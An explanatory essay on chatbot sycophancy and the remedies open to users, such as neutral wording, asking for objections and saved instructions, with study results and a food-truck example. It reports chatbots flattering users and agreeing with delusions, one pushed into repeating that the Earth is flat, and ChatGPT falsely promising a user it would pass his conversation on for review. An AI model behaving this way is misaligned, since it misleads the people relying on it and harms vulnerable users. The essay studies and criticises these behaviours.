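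One death can't show how often such things happen, or whether they happen more to older people. In this case, the man apparently failed to recognise that he was talking to an AI, which is an earlier failure than not recognising flattery. He seems to have believed that a woman was waiting for him, whereas nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew that they were talking to an AI. According to Reuters, the chat had opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but such a notice helps only a person who reads it, understands it and still remembers it when the chatbot says that it is real.

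## What users can do once they notice, and how well it works

A user who notices a chatbot's flattery can change the question or the chatbot's instructions to get a franker answer, check the answer with another chatbot or a person, or use the chatbot less. Researchers have tested changes to wording and instructions on more than a hundred models, but mostly with invented users. They have hardly tested the other options.

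### Asking instead of telling

Asking a neutral question is part of the last step, acting differently, but it also makes discounting easier because, if it works, the answer contains less flattery to discount.

The best-known test is *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each into ten statements, some of which began "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to each of the 440 questions and statements ten times.

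Two language models marked each reply from 0 to 3 on five traits, including flattery and excessive agreement, for a total sycophancy score out of 15. Replies to questions scored close to zero. Replies to statements scored higher, especially when the user sounded certain. The overall gap was 24 percentage points, which would be about 3.6 points on the 15-point scale. TechRadar's *Chatbots respond not just to what you ask, but how you ask* presents the gap as a measure of how often the models went along with the user, which the study didn't count.

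A bare question also contains no opinion for a model to agree with, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. Because the questions had no right answers, the study can't show that bare questions got more accurate replies.

Dubois and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy in replies to statements. The table, calculated from their estimates, gives the odds of a higher sycophancy score relative to a model that simply answered the statement.

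| What the model did | Relative odds of a higher score |
|---|---|
| Answered the statement | 1 |
| Answered "without being sycophantic", as instructed | 0.54 |
| Turned the statement into a question, then answered that | 0.38 |
| Answered a question that another model had made from the statement | 0.19 |

The last row is closest to a user writing a neutral question herself, because the answering model is never given her opinion. Replacing "I" with "the user" had much less effect (0.79 in a separate comparison), so avoiding the first person helps little if the opinion stays in the question. The study did not test hiding who wrote a piece of work.

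A question can also give away the answer the user wants. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, put 20 everyday decisions to 106 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and allowed them to answer only yes or no. When the question was "Is Luna the better choice?", about a name for a cat, or a similar one, the models agreed 48% of the time on average. Putting "I've settled on Luna" in front of it raised agreement by 24 points, and did so in 105 of the 106 models. (This 24 really is a share of answers.)

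Sounding unsure didn't help either. "Luna is the better choice, right?" got 41% agreement, while the same sentence ending in "maybe?" got 68%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that certainty increases sycophancy, since the unsure version may have got more agreement because a model can truthfully agree that either name might be better. The wording of neutral questions also mattered. Models agreed 71% of the time with "Should I go with Luna?" and 31% of the time when the question named both options. A user can therefore ask about each option separately and, if the chatbot approves of both, learn that its approval means little.

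Wording has less effect when people ask for open-ended advice about personal dilemmas. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) gave nine open-weight models the same situations in eight framings. Asking for reassurance or describing distress often increased sycophancy, and asking for an independent judgement tended to reduce it. But when people asked for open-ended personal advice, sycophancy was generally high in most framings.

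### Asking for the strongest objection

Asking a chatbot for objections helps users discount flattery, because the objections can include facts that a flattering answer leaves out. A user who only ignores the compliments still has a one-sided selection of facts.

In Batista and Griffiths' number game, people did better with examples that contradicted their guesses than with the default chatbot, and best with random examples. So the man with the food truck might learn more by asking how many food trucks in his city closed within three years than by asking what could go wrong with his, as long as he checks the figure.

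Two of the students Bo and colleagues interviewed said they always ask chatbots for alternatives or for the downsides of their ideas. Others described repeatedly asking "are you sure?" without success. That question adds pressure but no information, so it could overturn a correct answer as well as a wrong one. According to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), researchers in Cincinnati and Texas found that enough pushing could get a chatbot to repeat that the Earth is flat. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since the study.

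Asking a chatbot whether its own claims are true is no safer. Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month, eventually told it that OpenAI needed to know. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT falsely promised to pass the conversation on for review, then confirmed the promise when Brooks asked whether it was true.

### Standing instructions

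Most chatbots let users save instructions that apply to every conversation. A user needs to suspect a problem only once to write these instructions, which then work even when she doesn't notice one.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on eight recent models. A simulated user sent five messages in each conversation, often repeating a request or pushing back. The researchers scored sycophancy in 390 conversations and coldness in another 110, counting a reply as cold if, for example, it ignored or distorted feelings the user had shared. The table shows how often two of the models failed.

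| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | under 1% | 8.2% | under 1% |

Putting accuracy first nearly eliminated sycophancy in these two models but made them much colder. The balanced instructions avoided the coldness and still cut sycophancy by more than half. However, Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the balanced instructions to their own scoring rules and deliberately kept scenarios that were hard to pass. They also controlled all the instructions the models received, whereas a user's saved instructions are added to the company's.

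A Georgia Tech simulation supports this. Lee reports that a single instruction not to simply agree reduced replies that went along with delusions by 73.8%. This is a relative reduction, so how many such replies remain depends on the starting rate. If 40 replies in 100 had gone along with a delusion, about 10 still would. The simulation can't show whether a person experiencing a delusion would write such an instruction or leave it in place.

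The accuracy instructions did not make models stubborn, since all eight still changed their position when the user supplied good new evidence. A cruder instruction could lead a chatbot to criticise everything, as some users may fear, like the one that made Cheng and colleagues' critical chatbot condemn everybody.

### One business plan, three questions

Suppose the man with the food truck tests his chatbot. He first writes that he has decided to put his savings into the truck, and asks the chatbot what it thinks of his plan. He then pastes in the plan without saying whose it is, and asks whether the business is likely to make a profit within two years. Finally, he asks for the strongest reasons to reject the plan.

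Users can start a new chat each time, with memory turned off. Penn State describes a study of 38 people's everyday chatbot conversations over two weeks, which found that long conversations and stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with them.

If the chatbot is enthusiastic when the owner sounds committed to a plan but doubtful when he asks about the same plan neutrally, his wording probably affected the answer. Answers also vary by chance, so it helps to ask each question more than once. But the doubtful answer may still be wrong. In a hypothetical example, the chatbot assesses 100 good plans and 100 bad ones. When the owner sounds committed, it approves 95 of the good plans and 80 of the bad ones. When he asks neutrally, it approves only 70 of those 95 good plans and 35 of those 80 bad ones.

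| The chatbot's answers | Good plans | Bad plans | Chance that the plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves both times | 70 | 35 | 67% |
| Approves only for the committed owner | 25 | 45 | 36% |
| Rejects both times | 5 | 20 | 20% |

If both answers approve the plan, there is still a one in three chance that it is bad, and if they disagree, there is still a better than one in three chance that it is good. The answer given to the committed owner adds nothing to a neutral approval here, because the chatbot approves every plan for him that it would approve for a neutral reader. He mainly learns from it how much his wording matters.

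A chatbot asked for objections will produce some however good the plan is, so he can't judge the plan by how many it lists. An objection can still be useful if he can check it. If the chatbot says that his running costs are half the usual figure, he can ask an insurer and another trader. All three answers may also miss the same problem, such as roadworks that will close his pitch in the spring.

Users need a different test for quarrels, such as telling the chatbot about the argument from each side in separate chats. TWiT.tv describes how the presenter Mikah Sargent did this with GPT-6, using a made-up argument. If a chatbot supports whoever is telling the story, its support is no evidence that they are right. But two people rarely describe a real quarrel with the same facts, so a change of verdict may be justified.

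### Another chatbot, another person, or neither

Comparing models mainly helps users notice flattery, since a second answer can reveal the excess in the first. It works less well when both models have the same bias. The Decoder reports that, of the eleven models Cheng and colleagues tested, even the least approving one approved 38 percentage points more often than human advisers did, and the most approving 55 points more often. Two such models will often agree because both approve of nearly everything. Parikh warns that the 106 models came from only a handful of training pipelines, so a user who consults five chatbots may be getting far fewer than five independent opinions.

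Some models are less sycophantic than others, however. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26.2% of conversations without special instructions, well under half the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But it was also by far the coldest at the start, so switching models can involve the same trade-off as changing instructions.

Users can consult a person, which is one of the remedies Anthropic recommends, according to Noshin and colleagues. It is encouraging that the human advisers approved less often, though a friend may approve more readily than they did. A person may also know things the user left out. The man's wife, for instance, knows what else they need the savings for. None of these studies tested whether people make better decisions after discussing a chatbot's advice with someone else.

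Users can also limit their use, which reduces exposure without requiring them to catch each instance of flattery. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply. This suggests stopping early, although the researchers had designed the simulated users to keep pressuring the chatbot. On a companion app, closing the window may work better than saying goodbye.

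Users who leave a chatbot escape its flattery and engagement tactics but also lose its benefits, which for Conlon and Schwardmann's participants included more accurate decisions. The survey of Character.AI users can't show whether leaving improves well-being, because people chose for themselves whether to stay.

### What resistance costs

Most of these measures require the user to suspect something first, which many of the students in Bo and colleagues' study never did. The measures also take effort. Three chats and a call to an insurer are worthwhile to protect one's savings, but people won't do this for every email.

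Users can also resist good advice. One student in Bo and colleagues' study relied on chatbots less in general, believing that they wouldn't help with complex problems. The trial of training against sycophancy suggested that learning to write better prompts doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad.

Some users would also lose support they value. Dubois and colleagues warn that aggressive attempts to reduce sycophancy may make a chatbot seem less empathetic when emotional support is appropriate. People may also enjoy a challenging chatbot less, as Hall and Hart's participants did, so someone who sets strict instructions may well delete them within days.

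### Who should do the work

These drawbacks are a reason to change the models rather than rely on users. A better default would help people who never notice the problem, including those least able to protect themselves, without any effort on their part. Providers can also test thousands of conversations, while a user sees only her own. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers instruct the model to turn users' statements into questions before answering. TechRadar argues that the burden shouldn't fall entirely on users.

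Changing the models is not easy, though. Pulipaka and colleagues say that no training method reliably fixes sycophancy yet, because even carefully filtered training data can produce it. A fix may also work for only some wordings. Many of the newer models Parikh tested agreed less when a user ended with "right?" but more when the user announced a decision. A company that tested only the first wording could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

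The main objection is that users should keep the choice. Lee argues that agreeable AI exists partly because people choose it, and asks whether they would want a setting that made it disagree. Some LGBTQ+ users value a chatbot's affirmation because they get little from anyone else, and a company has no obvious right to decide that they should do without it. Automatic rewriting can also change what a user meant. Dubois and colleagues recommend exemptions for when people explicitly want reassurance.

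This objection is stronger for tone than for facts. The balanced instructions suggest that a chatbot can be warm while giving in much less often, so a provider could make accuracy the default and let users choose how gently they hear it. The man with the food truck might reasonably ask for encouragement, but that doesn't mean he has asked the chatbot to accept the wrong running costs, and he can't have chosen an error he doesn't know about.

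Quarrels are harder to handle because they often have no correct answer that a provider could make its chatbot stick to. A user who writes "just take my side tonight" knows she is getting support rather than a judgement, and a chatbot could reasonably give it within limits. If she asks who was at fault, she wants a judgement, and a provider whose chatbot automatically supports her has chosen support on her behalf.
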